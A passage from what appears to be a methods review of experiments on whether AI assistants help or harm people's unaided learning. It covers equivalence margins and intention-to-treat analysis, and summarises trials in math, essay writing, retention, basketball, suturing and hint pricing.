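Everyone lost the assistant at the same moment, so the gaps of about 19 and 28 points may reflect more than its availability. The later scores could also be lower because people were tired, or higher because they had learned something from the first four claims. Trattner therefore does not treat either gap as an estimate of the availability effect. If the researchers had randomly assigned each claim to be judged with or without AI, tiredness would have affected both sets of claims about equally.

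The probe can also affect results on the later test, since it gives the AI groups more time with the assistant. If the other groups answer the same number of claims alone, they get extra unaided practice. Researchers who want to measure the after-effect of practice itself can randomly assign part of each group to skip the probe, but they will need more participants. A small study can leave the probe out and estimate only the after-effect.

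Sometimes it would be wrong to switch an assistant off for an experiment. For example, a doctor who normally has one should not lose it during a real diagnosis. Trattner recommends using simulations or past cases instead.

### Nine possible results and an unresolved one

Researchers can use both quantities to place an assistant in a grid. Below, "level" means that any difference is too small to matter, and "behind" and "ahead" are relative to a named comparator.

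| | Behind the comparator later | Level with the comparator later | Ahead of the comparator later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assistant helps now** | Help now, at a later cost | Help "on loan" | Help now and later |
| **Assistant makes no real difference now** | Only a later cost | No real difference at either time | Only a later benefit |
| **Assistant hurts now** | Harm now and later | Harm now only | Harm now, benefit later |

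A study belongs in the grid only if its estimates are precise enough. Otherwise the result is unresolved, which will happen often. Trattner has not tested whether the nine categories help anyone choose or design a tool, and does not want people to use them as a certification score.

The middle column causes the most trouble because researchers often treat a difference that is not statistically significant as no difference. Suppose a small trial finds that assistant users score 3 points lower than people who practised alone, with a confidence interval from −12 to +6. This difference is not significant, but it is compatible with a loss of 12 points, which would be serious.

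To show that two groups perform equally well, researchers must first choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. If the margin is 5 points, they can claim equivalence only when the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5. The usual method runs two tests, each at the 5 percent level, one to rule out a difference below −5 and the other to rule out a difference above +5. This is the same as checking that a 90 percent interval lies within those limits. A large trial with an interval from −4 to −1 would show that the assistant's users did worse, but by too little to matter.

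The health-claims experiment did not establish whether making people judge the evidence first was worse than showing them the verdict first, or equally good. After a median of eight days, 474 people returned and judged 16 new claims without an AI verdict. The odds of a correct answer were about a fifth lower in the evidence-first group than in the verdict-first group, but the difference was just short of significance (p = 0.052). A test with a margin of 5 percentage points was also inconclusive.

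Fan and Chang (2026), in *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, randomly assigned 744 undergraduates at a Chinese university to one of four ways of writing reports. Students were asked to write four reports that way and then, immediately afterwards, a fifth without AI as the final test. Of the 744, 639 completed the test.

| How students wrote the four reports | Average on the unaided report (out of 24) |
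|---|---|
| AI wrote a draft, and the student evaluated and revised it | 16.0 |
| The student wrote a draft, and AI gave feedback | 14.6 |
| The student wrote a draft, AI revised it, and the student accepted or rejected each change | 15.9 |
| No AI | 14.6 |

Fan and Chang set an equivalence margin of 0.30 standard deviations before collecting data. The difference between AI feedback and no AI was almost exactly zero, and its 95 percent interval, −0.22 to +0.22, fell within that margin, so they could conclude that the two were equivalent. The other two AI groups beat the no-AI group by about 0.35 standard deviations. Pooling all three AI groups gives an advantage of 0.23, which is too high for AI feedback and too low for the other two.

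A finding of equivalence also applies only to the outcome tested. The students whose drafts AI had revised wrote better reports than the no-AI group, but they were no better at finding errors planted in an AI-written report.

The width of the margin is a matter of judgment. A margin of 0.30 is fairly wide, since the drop in the second fraction experiment was only 0.20. One team could report a drop as harm while another team ignores a drop of the same size, so a claim that two groups are equivalent means little without the margin.

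### Comparing groups as the researchers assigned them

People do not always use an assistant when researchers give them one. Leaving out those who never opened it could make the group no longer comparable with the control group, because they may be the strongest students, who find the exercises easy.

The standard solution is an intention-to-treat analysis, in which researchers keep everyone in the group they were assigned to, whatever they then did. This preserves the fair comparison that random assignment created. The estimate is then the effect of being offered the tool, with some people using it more than others, as OpenAI explains in describing its own trial of a study tool. Schools and employers often need to know this effect, because they can provide a tool more easily than they can control how people use it. But if hardly anyone opens the tool, the estimate will be close to zero,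 and researchers will learn little about the effect of heavy use.

A strict intention-to-treat analysis includes everyone assigned to a group, even people who never took the final test. Fan and Chang point out that their analysis doesn't meet this standard because 105 students have no final score. Many trials have the same gap, and researchers then have to check how much the missing scores could change the result.

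### A chatbot and a tutor in Turkish classrooms

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in the autumn of 2023 with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school, in about 50 classes across three grades. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without laptops, books or notes. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

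The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. The control classes worked with their textbooks and notes. The others also had laptops with a chat program that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. One version of the program was similar to ChatGPT, and its hidden instructions contained little more than the problem and a request to help. The instructions for the other version, GPT Tutor, also included the correct solution, the teachers' list of common mistakes, and a direction to give hints step by step and never the full solution.

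An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the average scores for the control group and the estimated effect of each program, adjusted for students' earlier grades and other factors. Added together, they come to:

| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

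The published abstract gives the differences as percentages of the control group's scores. The chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and the tutor raised them by 127 percent, but the chatbot group scored 17 percent lower on the exam, a difference of a little over five points out of 100.

The five-point deficit compares the chatbot users with students who practiced in the ordinary way. The standard errors imply a 95 percent interval from roughly −10 to −1 points. The trial had no group that skipped practice, so nobody can tell whether the chatbot users learned less from their practice than the control group did or learned nothing at all. They might have scored higher than students who spent the half hour without practicing.

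Students who had practiced with the tutor scored an average of 0.4 points lower on the unaided exam than students who had used books and notes, with a 95 percent interval for the difference from about −3 to +2. Bastani and colleagues report no equivalence margin. The tutor would count as equivalent to books and notes under a margin of 5 points but not under a margin of 2. It more than doubled practice scores but had no detectable benefit on the exam.

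The most useful comparison for someone designing an assistant is between the two AI groups. Both had laptops, the same model and the same chat window, so AI use alone can't explain the difference in their exam scores. The tutor group scored 2.8 points higher before adjustment, with an interval from 0.5 to 5.2, and about 5 points higher after adjustment.

The tutor held back answers, but it also had the correct solutions, which the chatbot lacked. When the researchers asked the chatbot for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51 percent of the time. The chatbot's users might have done badly on the exam because they had learned wrong methods from it.

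Bastani and colleagues checked whether the chatbot's mistakes had taught students the wrong methods. On practice problems where the chatbot often used the wrong method, its users got lower practice scores. If they had learned that method, they should also have done worse on the matching exam problems than the chatbot group's other results would predict, but they did not do noticeably worse. Most of their opening messages asked for the answer or repeated the question, while tutor users more often asked for help or tried an answer of their own. Chatbot users most likely copied answers without thinking about them, but this evidence is indirect. To test this explanation directly, researchers would need a third program that gives complete and correct answers, which would also be closer to what students have now.

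The trial did not measure how access to the chatbot during the exam would have affected scores. The chatbot group scored 15 points lower on the exam than in practice, but the exam had different problems, and the students had lost their books as well as the chatbot. To isolate the chatbot's effect, the researchers would have had to let some randomly chosen students keep it during the exam.

In five class sessions, students did not get their assigned program because laptops arrived late, the software failed or a teacher did not realise that it was an AI session. The researchers kept those classes in their assigned groups, as intention-to-treat analysis requires, and leaving the sessions out made no difference to either exam result. A more serious concern is that the main analysis omits students who did not complete a background survey. Students filled it in over the course of the term, so the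 AI sessions could have affected who completed it. But including the omitted students makes the chatbot's after-effect slightly worse, at −6.9 points, so the exclusion did not produce the negative result.

This is stronger evidence than the short online experiments offer, because both the practice and the exam counted toward students' grades and staff watched for use of other websites and programs during the sessions. It also shows again that users' impressions are a poor guide to how much they learned. Chatbot users did not think they had learned less than the control group, and tutor users thought they had done better on the exam when they had not.

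The tutor's result is specific to its design. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, as saying that they had tested one tool "with fairly simple prompt engineering". A better tutor might beat books and notes, and the same comparison would show it.

### Adopting AI text or taking a position first

*Borrowed or kept?* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026; not the team that ran the fraction experiments) compared two ways of writing with the same AI model. Chinese-speaking students and early-career workers, recruited online, wrote an argument of 300 to 500 words about either banning private cars from city centres or a four-day working week. About 15 to 20 minutes later, everyone wrote about the other topic without AI. Two raters who did not know which group each writer was in scored the reasoning from 1 to 7.

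The researchers told one group to have AI write the essay and to change as little as possible. They hid the AI from a second group until each writer had submitted a position and an outline of three to five points. These writers then had to compare their points with the AI's, record at least one disagreement and write the final text in their own words. A third group wrote without AI. The paper calls the first group's way of working "dependent", but these writers had only followed an instruction once.

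| Comparison on the unaided essay | Difference in reasoning score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted AI text, against no AI | −0.38 | −0.59 to −0.18 |
| Own position first, against no AI | +0.21 | +0.01 to +0.41 |
| Own position first, against adopted AI text | +0.59 | Entirely above zero |

The adopters did worse than people who had written their first essay alone. The people who took a position first did not do worse and may have done slightly better, but that advantage was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for testing three outcomes. They had originally planned to test this comparison against a margin of 0.3 standard deviations, but they had chosen the margin after they had the data, so they dropped the test and reported the interval instead. That was the right decision, because anyone who has seen the interval can choose a margin that it passes.

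The +0.59 is the difference between two groups who used the same model with the same system prompt. As in Turkey, people's unaided scores depended on the kind of help they had received, so this kind of test can distinguish between two assistant designs as well as between AI and no AI. It can't show which part of a design made the difference. The people who took a position first also compared arguments, rewrote more and spent about a minute longer on the essay, so Liu, Guo and colleagues attribute the result to the whole way of working. Both ways of working were also extreme, since few people accept everything an AI writes and few would avoid using it until they had an outline.

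The experiment is also a harder test of intention-to-treat analysis, because the researchers assigned 900 people but included only 659 in the main results. They removed people who failed attention checks, did not finish or gave careless answers, as well as 69 people in the no-AI group whose essays looked AI-written. They could not run an equivalent check in the other groups, so the no-AI group lost 35 percent of its members, while the AI groups lost 20 and 24 percent. Uneven exclusions like this made the result of the first fraction experiment hard to trust.

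Here the researchers could check how much the exclusions mattered. Putting the 69 excluded people back left the adopters' deficit at −0.38. Including everyone who had written a second essay gave −0.41, and estimating the missing scores for all 900 gave −0.39. The deficit lost statistical significance only under the very unfavourable assumption that the adopters who dropped out would have written at the 80th percentile of their group and the no-AI dropouts at the 20th percentile of theirs. The exclusions therefore probably do not explain the result.

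The choice of comparator is a bigger problem. The no-AI group had just written a whole essay alone, while the adopters had written very little. The −0.38 could mean that adopting AI text made people careless, or that the adopters had missed a warm-up. Scores on a short essay written before the experiment give some evidence against the warm-up explanation. The no-AI group scored about the same on that essay and the final one, while the adopters scored 0.49 lower on the final one. But the pre-experiment essay was less than half as long and on another subject, and the no-AI group may have gained from the warm-up and lost as much through tiredness.

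A fourth group that spent the first session on an unrelated task could separate these explanations. Trattner's protocol requires such a group, and Liu, Guo and colleagues recommend one for future work. If that group also scored about 0.38 below the people who wrote alone, the adopters would have lost only the benefit of practice. If it matched the people who wrote alone, adopting AI text would have left the adopters worse off than not writing at all.

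## Delayed tests of retention and transfer

Most of the trials described so far tested people on the same day they used the assistant. Teachers and employers usually care more about how people will do a month later, and on problems slightly different from the ones they practised.

Trattner's formula for the after-effect includes the delay before the test (τ) and the distance between the practised items and the test items (d). A retention test has a long delay and a d near zero, while a transfer test has a larger d and can be given after any delay.

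Both groups can forget some of what they learned while the after-effect stays the same. If the clerks who practised alone fall from seven correct invoices to five, and those who used the assistant fall from five to three, the gap between the groups is still two invoices.

An immediate test measures retention poorly because the material is still fresh, as it was for the people in the 1978 memory experiment who had just restudied. Immediate tests often measure transfer poorly too, because researchers tend to write questions that match the practice, as they did in the Turkish trial.

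### Designing a delayed posttest

The best delay before a test depends on how long people need to remember the material. A student with an exam next week needs it for a week, while a nurse who carries out a procedure twice a year needs to remember it for months. People may also study during a long delay, and how they study affects the result. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, gave undergraduates an AI-assisted pretest and a lesson, then randomly assigned them to different kinds of review over seven weeks. Those who repeatedly recalled the material at intervals did better at the end than those who studied with AI however they liked. Everyone took the pretest, so the trial can't show whether its benefits last.

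How far the new questions should differ from the practised ones depends on what people are meant to have learned. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a sports drink helps adults who don't exercise regularly, when the only trial used trained athletes. Someone might remember only the verdict on the drink, or might learn to ask whether a study tested the right people, which is a rule that works on other topics.

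A near-transfer question might apply that rule to another sports drink. Trattner proposes a question that requires farther transfer, about a reading app for adults whose only trial tested children. Researchers can also include claims that require a rule nobody practised. If scores rise as much on those claims as on the others, people have probably become more careful or more suspicious in general.

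People seldom notice without a hint that a new case calls for a rule they know, so a transfer test is much easier when it names the rule.

The delayed test's rules on other resources should cover saved conversations with the assistant as well as books and notes. A participant who rereads a chatbot's old explanation is not working from memory, even if the assistant itself is no longer available.

Taking a test can affect scores on a later one, because recalling something is practice. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had used ChatGPT did better on the programming task but scored 41 percent on a retention quiz immediately afterwards, compared with 53 percent for those who had worked without it. After 48 hours, the scores were 39 and 52 percent. They may have barely changed because students forget little in two days, or because the first quiz refreshed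 their memories. Researchers can separate these explanations by giving the immediate quiz to only a randomly chosen half of each group.

Some people don't return for the delayed test, which can bias the comparison even if equal numbers leave each group, because one group might lose its weakest students and the other its busiest. Building the test into ordinary work avoids a separate appointment. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses data from a mathematics program that randomly devotes about one question in 30 to checking retention, regardless of what the software estimates the student has mastered.

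### Relearning speed

A skill that looks lost may come back quickly. Two clerks may both find five errors out of ten, but one may get back to eight after a short review while the other needs another day of training.

Hermann Ebbinghaus, who published the first experiments on forgetting in 1885, measured this as savings:

> savings = (practice needed the first time − practice needed to relearn) / practice needed the first time

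If a clerk first needed 40 invoices to reach a standard and needs 10 to reach it again six months later, the savings are 75 percent. In the Bjorks' terms, retrieval strength has fallen but storage strength remains.

Savings in relearning could help distinguish deskilling from never-skilling. A person who once had the skill should relearn it faster than a beginner would learn it, while a person whose assistant always did the work may have little to relearn. To compare two groups, researchers would give everyone the delayed test first, because relearning would raise their scores. They would then have everyone practise without AI until they reached the same standard, and count the attempts. The four trials below did not measure relearning, so they cannot show whether a low score reflects a lasting loss.

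### A gain that shrank over a week

In July 2026, Contractor and Reyes reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* that access to AI raised students' unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and that the gain was the same size a week later. In an October revision, they put the initial gain at 0.28 and the gain a week later at 0.21. The figures below come from the revision unless otherwise noted.

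The participants were 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, an American liberal arts college. Each had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Everyone had a short introductory text and could use the web. One group could also use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account open on the computer. All students then took a five-question test without any resources.

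About a week later, the students returned for a ten-question test and a second essay on the same topic, again without resources. The researchers had not told them that more tests were coming, and only 5 percent had looked anything up in between. Students earned lottery tickets for correct answers and good essays. They received 5 dollars for attending only the first session and 50 dollars for attending both, and 97 percent came back.

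| Outcome | Effect of AI access | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Test straight after learning | +0.28 SD (7.2 percentage points) | 0.021 |
| Essay written with AI allowed | +0.34 SD | 0.024 |
| Test a week later | +0.21 SD (3.9 percentage points) | 0.068 |
| Unaided essay a week later | +0.24 SD | 0.083 |

The gain in test scores a week later is less certain than the July version suggested. That version estimated it at 5.1 points, with a 95 percent interval that excluded zero. The revision estimates it at 3.9 points, with an interval from just below zero to about 8. A real gain is still the most likely explanation, especially as the essay results also suggest one. But the trial can't establish how much of the first gain of 7.2 points lasted, because the drop to 3.9 could easily be chance.

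The delayed test is better evidence than the immediate one in one respect, because there is no sign that students broke its rules. Nobody admitted to doing so, and the supervisors saw no one do it. Students in the AI group later admitted to breaking the rules of the immediate test more often than other students did, even though two supervisors watched each room. Excluding those who admitted it cuts the immediate gain from 0.28 to 0.15.

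The first essays mix the students' work with the AI's. A detector classed 29 percent of the text in the AI group as machine-written, compared with 7 percent in the other group. The second essays had almost no such text, so their higher ratings are better evidence of learning. In July the unaided essays were significantly better on style and relevance, while in October they were better on style and use of evidence. Because these results varied, the overall rating deserves more weight than any one of them.

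### How the students used AI

About two thirds of the students with the ChatGPT account used it. The most common use was asking for explanations (56 percent of the whole AI group), while 29 percent had it draft text. The AI group spent as long on the task as the other students, but a little less of that time writing and a little more reading and searching.

A research assistant read the conversations and sorted the users by whether AI had worked with them, done the work for them, or both. Those who had AI do the work had their first essays rated 1.5 standard deviations higher than the control group's. A week later their unaided essays were no better than the control group's. Students who had used AI mainly for explanations scored 0.24 standard deviations above the control group on the later test, but the difference was not significant.

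This is limited evidence, because only 9 percent of users, about six people, had AI do the work and nothing else. In the July version, where a language model sorted the users, the figure was 32 percent. This group's later test scores were slightly above the control group's in the July version and slightly below them in the October version. In both versions, their advantage in essay quality disappeared once they wrote alone. Students also chose how to use AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in the topic to begin with.

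### A loss after 45 days

Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, found that students allowed to use ChatGPT to research a topic scored lower on a later test than students who were not. The 120 business students at a Brazilian university had two weeks to research a topic in artificial intelligence and prepare a ten-minute talk for eight to ten classmates. Half could use ChatGPT, and the other half used notes, libraries and ordinary web search. After 45 days, they took a supervised surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions. The ChatGPT group got 57.5 percent right and the other group 68.5 percent (d = 0.68, with an interval from 0.24 to 1.12).

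Barcaui gave no test immediately after the talks, so the result does not show whether the ChatGPT group learned less in the first place, forgot faster, or both. The paper's graph shows a steeper forgetting curve for that group, but Barcaui set both groups to 100 percent on the first day and drew smooth lines from there to their later scores.

It is also unclear what the students were supposed to have retained. According to one passage, each student prepared a single topic, while the test drew evenly on all the topics. If so, most questions covered material that a student had at best heard about from classmates, and the test would be a poor measure of how well students remembered their own topics. According to another passage, every student studied all the topics.

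Only 85 students took the test, 43 from the ChatGPT group and 42 from the other group. Those from the ChatGPT group scored 1.1 points out of ten lower on average. Dropout probably didn't create the whole gap, because the two full groups would have had the same average only if the missing ChatGPT users had outscored the missing students from the other group by about 2.6 points. A smaller bias from dropout could still have changed the size of the gap.

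ChatGPT users also reported studying for less time, 3.2 hours compared with 5.8 for the others. Adjusting for study time reduces the score gap from 1.1 points to 0.65, which is still statistically significant. But the students chose how long to study, and the adjustment relies on their memories. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The means and standard deviations for study time imply a t statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) of about 11, but the paper gives 4.9. The adjusted gap is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT lowered scores other than by shortening study time.

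### Basketball and suturing

In two trials of physical skills, people who had practised with AI guidance did better than the comparison groups when tested without it. In *From generative-AI feedback to sport skill learning*, Dong and Zhang (2026) randomly assigned 240 Chinese undergraduates to AI or instructor feedback during an eight-week basketball course. In the AI group, an assistant scored each student's technique after every block of free throws, and an AI model turned the scores into a short message with one correction and a target for the next block. The other group got spoken feedback from an instructor at the same points. Both groups did the same amount of practice.

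| Free throws scored, without feedback | AI feedback | Instructor feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 43.2% | 43.6% |
| Straight after the course | 61.8% | 55.2% |
| 14 days later | 58.9% | 52.7% |

After adjustment, the AI group was still 6.1 percentage points ahead at 14 days, with an interval from 3.7 to 8.5. Both groups declined by about the same amount, so the AI group had learned more during the course but did not forget more slowly. Dropout is a minor concern, since 229 students took the last test.

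The trial doesn't show that an AI coaches better than a person using the same method. The AI's messages were written and followed a fixed format, and students had to write down what they would focus on next. An instructor with a printed form might have achieved the same results. People also had to watch and score every block before the AI could comment. The final test used the same shot from the same line, so it measured retention. Shots from other positions might have tested transfer.

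*Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) trained 24 novice surgeons to stitch wounds in pig kidneys with a surgical robot. During practice, half saw a line on the screen predicting where an expert would move the instrument next. Everyone did ten trials over a week, with no guidance in the first, fifth and tenth. At the tenth, the guided group took 310 seconds on average and the control group 383. The largest gap left in the wound was 3.5 millimetres for the guided group and 5.3 for the control group. The guided group did better on six of eight measures, but did not make detectably fewer errors.

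The assessment in the fifth trial followed a guided trial on the same day, while the one in the tenth came two days after the last guided trial. The tenth trial therefore tested retention over a short delay, though Zhou and colleagues rightly say that they did not assess long-term retention or transfer to real operations. The unguided trials also gave the trainees some independent practice, which may have helped them perform without the line. Each group had only 12 people, so the result is promising at most.

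### What could explain the conflict

| Trial | Comparison group | Test | Delay | AI group's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor and Reyes | Studied without AI for the same time | Knowledge and an essay | 7 days | Probably ahead |
| Barcaui | Studied without AI for longer | Knowledge | 45 days | Behind |
| *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* | Programmed without AI | Retention quiz | 2 days | Behind |
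| Dong and Zhang | Got feedback from an instructor | Free throws | 14 days | Ahead |
| Zhou and colleagues | Practised without the line | Suturing | 2 days | Ahead on most measures |

Study time is the most obvious difference between the Middlebury and Brazilian trials. At Middlebury, everyone had the same 35 minutes, and students who saved time on writing spent it reading. In Brazil, students could stop when the talk was ready, and those with ChatGPT stopped much sooner. AI could help people learn more per hour but still leave them knowing less if they study for fewer hours. Contractor and Reyes make this point and don't claim that AI will raise learning overall. Barcaui's adjustment gives this explanation some support, but a proper test would randomly assign both access to AI and whether study time is fixed or free.

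How people used the assistant probably also matters. Barcaui did not report what the students asked ChatGPT to do, so nobody can tell whether this explains the difference between the two trials. Better evidence comes from six experiments, found by Contractor and Reyes, in which researchers randomly steered people toward different uses of the same AI tool. In four of them, including the Turkish trial, steering people toward doing more of the thinking raised their later test scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. In the other two, it had no detectable effect on learning. In one of these, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores.

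Whether a test covers knowledge or a procedure can't explain the main conflict, because Contractor and Reyes tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and so did Barcaui. It might explain why the physical trials went well. A chatbot can write a student's essay, but learners in the physical trials did all the practice themselves, even when they had basketball feedback or a line on the screen to help them. This fits the older tracking experiment, in which the benefit disappeared when another person physically guided the learner's movements. The explanation remains a guess, since no one has compared AI that gives advice with AI that does the task for the same physical skill.

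The choice of comparison group doesn't explain the main conflict either, apart from the difference in hours, because both control groups studied with ordinary non-AI sources. It does affect how to interpret the basketball result. Outperforming an instructor is harder than outperforming no feedback, but the size of the advantage also depends on how good the instructor's brief comments were.

The remaining explanation is the delay. The Middlebury gain may have been shrinking, and might have vanished or reversed by day 45. But nothing in the data shows a reversal, and the programming students who had used ChatGPT were already behind on the first day. To test this explanation, researchers would have to teach everyone the same way and randomly assign them to be tested after, say, a day, a week or six weeks. Testing different people at each delay would also keep earlier tests from affecting later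 ones.

### Predictions from a model of checking

Trattner makes the vague idea that people retain what they work out for themselves easier to test by modelling it mathematically for one task, judging whether evidence supports a claim. In the model, people practise with an assistant that gives a verdict, then read a correct explanation from another source. How much they retain depends mainly on how often they check the evidence before reading the explanation. A failed attempt counts as a check, but copying a correct verdict does not.

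People check less when they trust the assistant more. Their estimate of its reliability combines what they have heard with what they have seen:

> estimated reliability = (κρ₀ + m) / (κ + n)

Here ρ₀ is the stated reliability, κ is the number of verdicts that statement counts for, n is the number of verdicts seen so far, and m is the number of those that were right. Suppose someone hears that the assistant is right 80 percent of the time and gives this the weight of ten verdicts. After seeing ten correct verdicts, they estimate its reliability at (8 + 10) / 20, or 90 percent. A warning therefore wears off if the person never sees an error.

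A second equation describes how strongly someone remembers a rule at time t:

> A(t) = ln( e^β + Σ wⱼ (t − tⱼ)^(−rⱼ) )

The term β is the rule's strength before practice. Each practice claim j, seen at time tⱼ, adds a memory trace that fades at rate rⱼ. The trace's weight wⱼ is 1 if the person checked the evidence and much less if they only read the explanation. Traces fade faster if the rule was already strong when the person practised it, which is why memories from spaced practice last longer in the model.

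The most useful prediction is for an experiment in which the assistant is always right but researchers tell some people that it sometimes errs. If people only have to give a verdict on a study, they can copy the assistant's, so the warning should make them check more and judge better months later. If they instead have to say which change to the study would alter the verdict, they have to check anyway, so the warning should make no difference.

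Trattner has only simulated this, so the results follow from the model's assumptions and are not evidence about people. In simulated tests 90 days after practice, the warning raised accuracy by a median of 2.4 percentage points when people could copy the verdict. With no warning, requiring a check raised it by 5.8. The gains were larger at 90 days than at 7, so a one-week trial might miss an effect that matters later.

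A competing explanation is that doubt also makes people check more carefully, so the warning should help even when the task requires a check. But in the simulations, doubling what people learn under doubt added only about 0.9 points when a check was required, which is probably too small for a trial of realistic size to detect. The model also assumes short rules that learners can already try to apply, followed by reliable feedback, so applying it to the Middlebury essays or the Brazilian talks would be a further guess.

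## Measuring dependence on the assistant

People use "dependence" for at least four findings about an assistant's users. The users may do much better with the assistant than without it, which is a large availability effect. They may be unable to do the task alone. They may ask for help even when its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. Or they may overestimate how well they would do on their own.

How much an assistant helps, how well someone works without it, whether they choose to use it and how well they expect to do alone can vary separately. A skilled accountant might close a company's books in an hour with a spreadsheet and need two days with paper and a calculator, but can still do the work. A trainee who gets one set of books in ten right alone, and two in ten with a poor assistant, gains little from the assistant and can't do the job either way. A clerk who finds nearly every invoice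 error unaided might still pay for AI hints on easy invoices, out of habit or boredom. Another clerk might expect to get nine invoices out of ten right alone and get only five.

Only the trainee's inability and the first clerk's reluctance are dependence in the strict sense, and the assistant may not have caused either. The trainee may never have been able to do the bookkeeping. Trattner cites a 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues in which people made better decisions with assistance, and the researchers detected no loss of skill afterwards.

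Users may mean something different by "dependence." In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults associated AI dependence with constant use, handing tasks over, and feeling that their abilities were fading. A questionnaire can record these habits and feelings but can't establish what people can do alone.

### Putting a price on hints

Charging for help is one way to measure how much people want it. Wu, Belem and colleagues did this with logic puzzles in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026). They recruited 150 American adults with university degrees and analysed data from 124 of them. Each puzzle showed six objects and five rules that together allowed only one order. Participants had two attempts at each puzzle and then saw the solution. Some objects had markings that were associated with certain positions, so participants who noticed this could get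 faster with practice.

Everyone worked alone for about eight minutes, practised for 20 minutes, then worked alone for about eight minutes again. During practice, two of the three groups could click a button for a hint, which revealed the correct place of one randomly chosen object. The "AI" giving the hints was simulated and always right. A solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents during practice. A hint cost one group 0.1 points and the other 0.18, or about 1.5 and 2.7 cents.

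| | No hints | Hints at 0.18 points | Hints at 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 42 | 39 | 43 |
| Average number of hints requested | None available | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Gain in correct objects per minute, from first phase to last | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Seconds per puzzle in the last phase | 92 | 87 | 112 |

People bought twice as many hints at the lower price, and those with lower-priced hints improved less than those with no hints. Both results are weak. Wu, Belem and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction, and accepted a 10 percent risk of a false alarm. With ordinary two-sided tests, the p-values would be roughly 0.14 for the number of hints and 0.20 for the improvement.

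Accuracy in the last phase did not differ between the groups (p = 0.91), but people who had practised with cheap hints took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than those who had practised without hints (p = 0.01). On average, all three groups did better at the end than at the start.

The researchers also compared people by whether they had asked for hints. In the last phase, the 49 who had asked at least once placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, and the 75 who had never asked placed 3.86. But 42 of those 75 had no hint button, and the other 33 chose not to buy hints, perhaps because they found the puzzles easy. Because people with the button chose whether to take hints, the gap doesn't show that hints slowed anyone down.

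The study shows why a score earned with help is a poor predictor of unaided performance. When the researchers predicted everyone's final speed from their practice speed, they overestimated the speed of people who had taken hints by an average of 0.22 objects per minute and underestimated the rest by an average of 0.15.

### Solo share and the ability model

Two people can buy the same number of hints, but one may ask as soon as the puzzle appears while the other works on it for a minute first. The researchers therefore calculated each person's solo share, the fraction of time on each puzzle spent working before asking for help, averaged across puzzles. Someone who asks 60 seconds into a 100-second puzzle has a solo share of 0.6 on that puzzle. If they solve the next one without a hint, their solo share on it is 1, and their average over the two is 0.8.

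They then asked whether people with a higher solo share improved more. Speed and accuracy are both imperfect signs of skill, since a person can be slow because they are careful or fast because they are guessing. So the researchers built a statistical model that treats ability as a hidden quantity and estimates it from both:

1. Each person starts with some ability. Higher ability makes them more accurate and faster in the first phase, with some random variation in each.
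2. Their ability changes during practice by an amount that depends on where they started and on their solo share:

> change = α₀ + α₁ × (starting ability) + α₂ × (solo share) + individual variation

3. Their final ability is their starting ability plus this change, and it determines their speed and accuracy in the last phase in the same way as before.

The model estimates these quantities together, with a range of plausible values for each. An average person clearly improved (α₀ = 0.67, on a scale where 1 is about one standard deviation), and people who started lower improved more (α₁ = −0.53). The estimate for solo share was α₂ = 0.125, with a 95 percent interval from 0.002 to 0.246. The researchers calculated that one more minute of solo work, out of 20, was associated with 1.5 percent higher accuracy and 2.5 percent faster answers. The number of hints people bought was not predictive once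 the model accounted for starting ability.

The estimate for solo share is fragile. People without a hint button had to work alone, so their solo share was high whatever their habits, and part of the association may reflect which group they were in. When the researchers added the groups to the model, the estimate fell to 0.114 and its interval included zero. Solo share also counts idle time as independent work. It is easy and sensible for developers to log, but nobody has yet shown that raising it makes people learn more.

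### Hints that reveal more

*The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier experiment with the same kind of puzzle. It varied how much each hint revealed, and the analysis included 132 people. One group's hints gave the position of one object, another group's gave the positions of three, and a third group had no hints. People in the groups with hints could ask for one per puzzle, and lost 0.2 points for asking if they then solved the puzzle.

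The fuller hints seemed to do less harm, although they left less to work out. People with three-object hints did better than the no-hint group during practice and about as well afterwards. People with one-object hints did no better than the no-hint group during practice and somewhat worse afterwards. These differences, too, were significant only at the 10 percent level.

A one-object hint could be useless because it sometimes repeated information already in the rules. People rated these hints as less helpful than the other group rated theirs, yet they still asked for one on 22 percent of puzzles. On those puzzles, their solo share was 0.65, compared with 0.95 in the no-hint group. Asking for help therefore went with a lower solo share, but there was almost no availability effect, the reverse of the accountant's case. The researchers suspect that the hints interrupted people's thinking without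 making the puzzle much easier.

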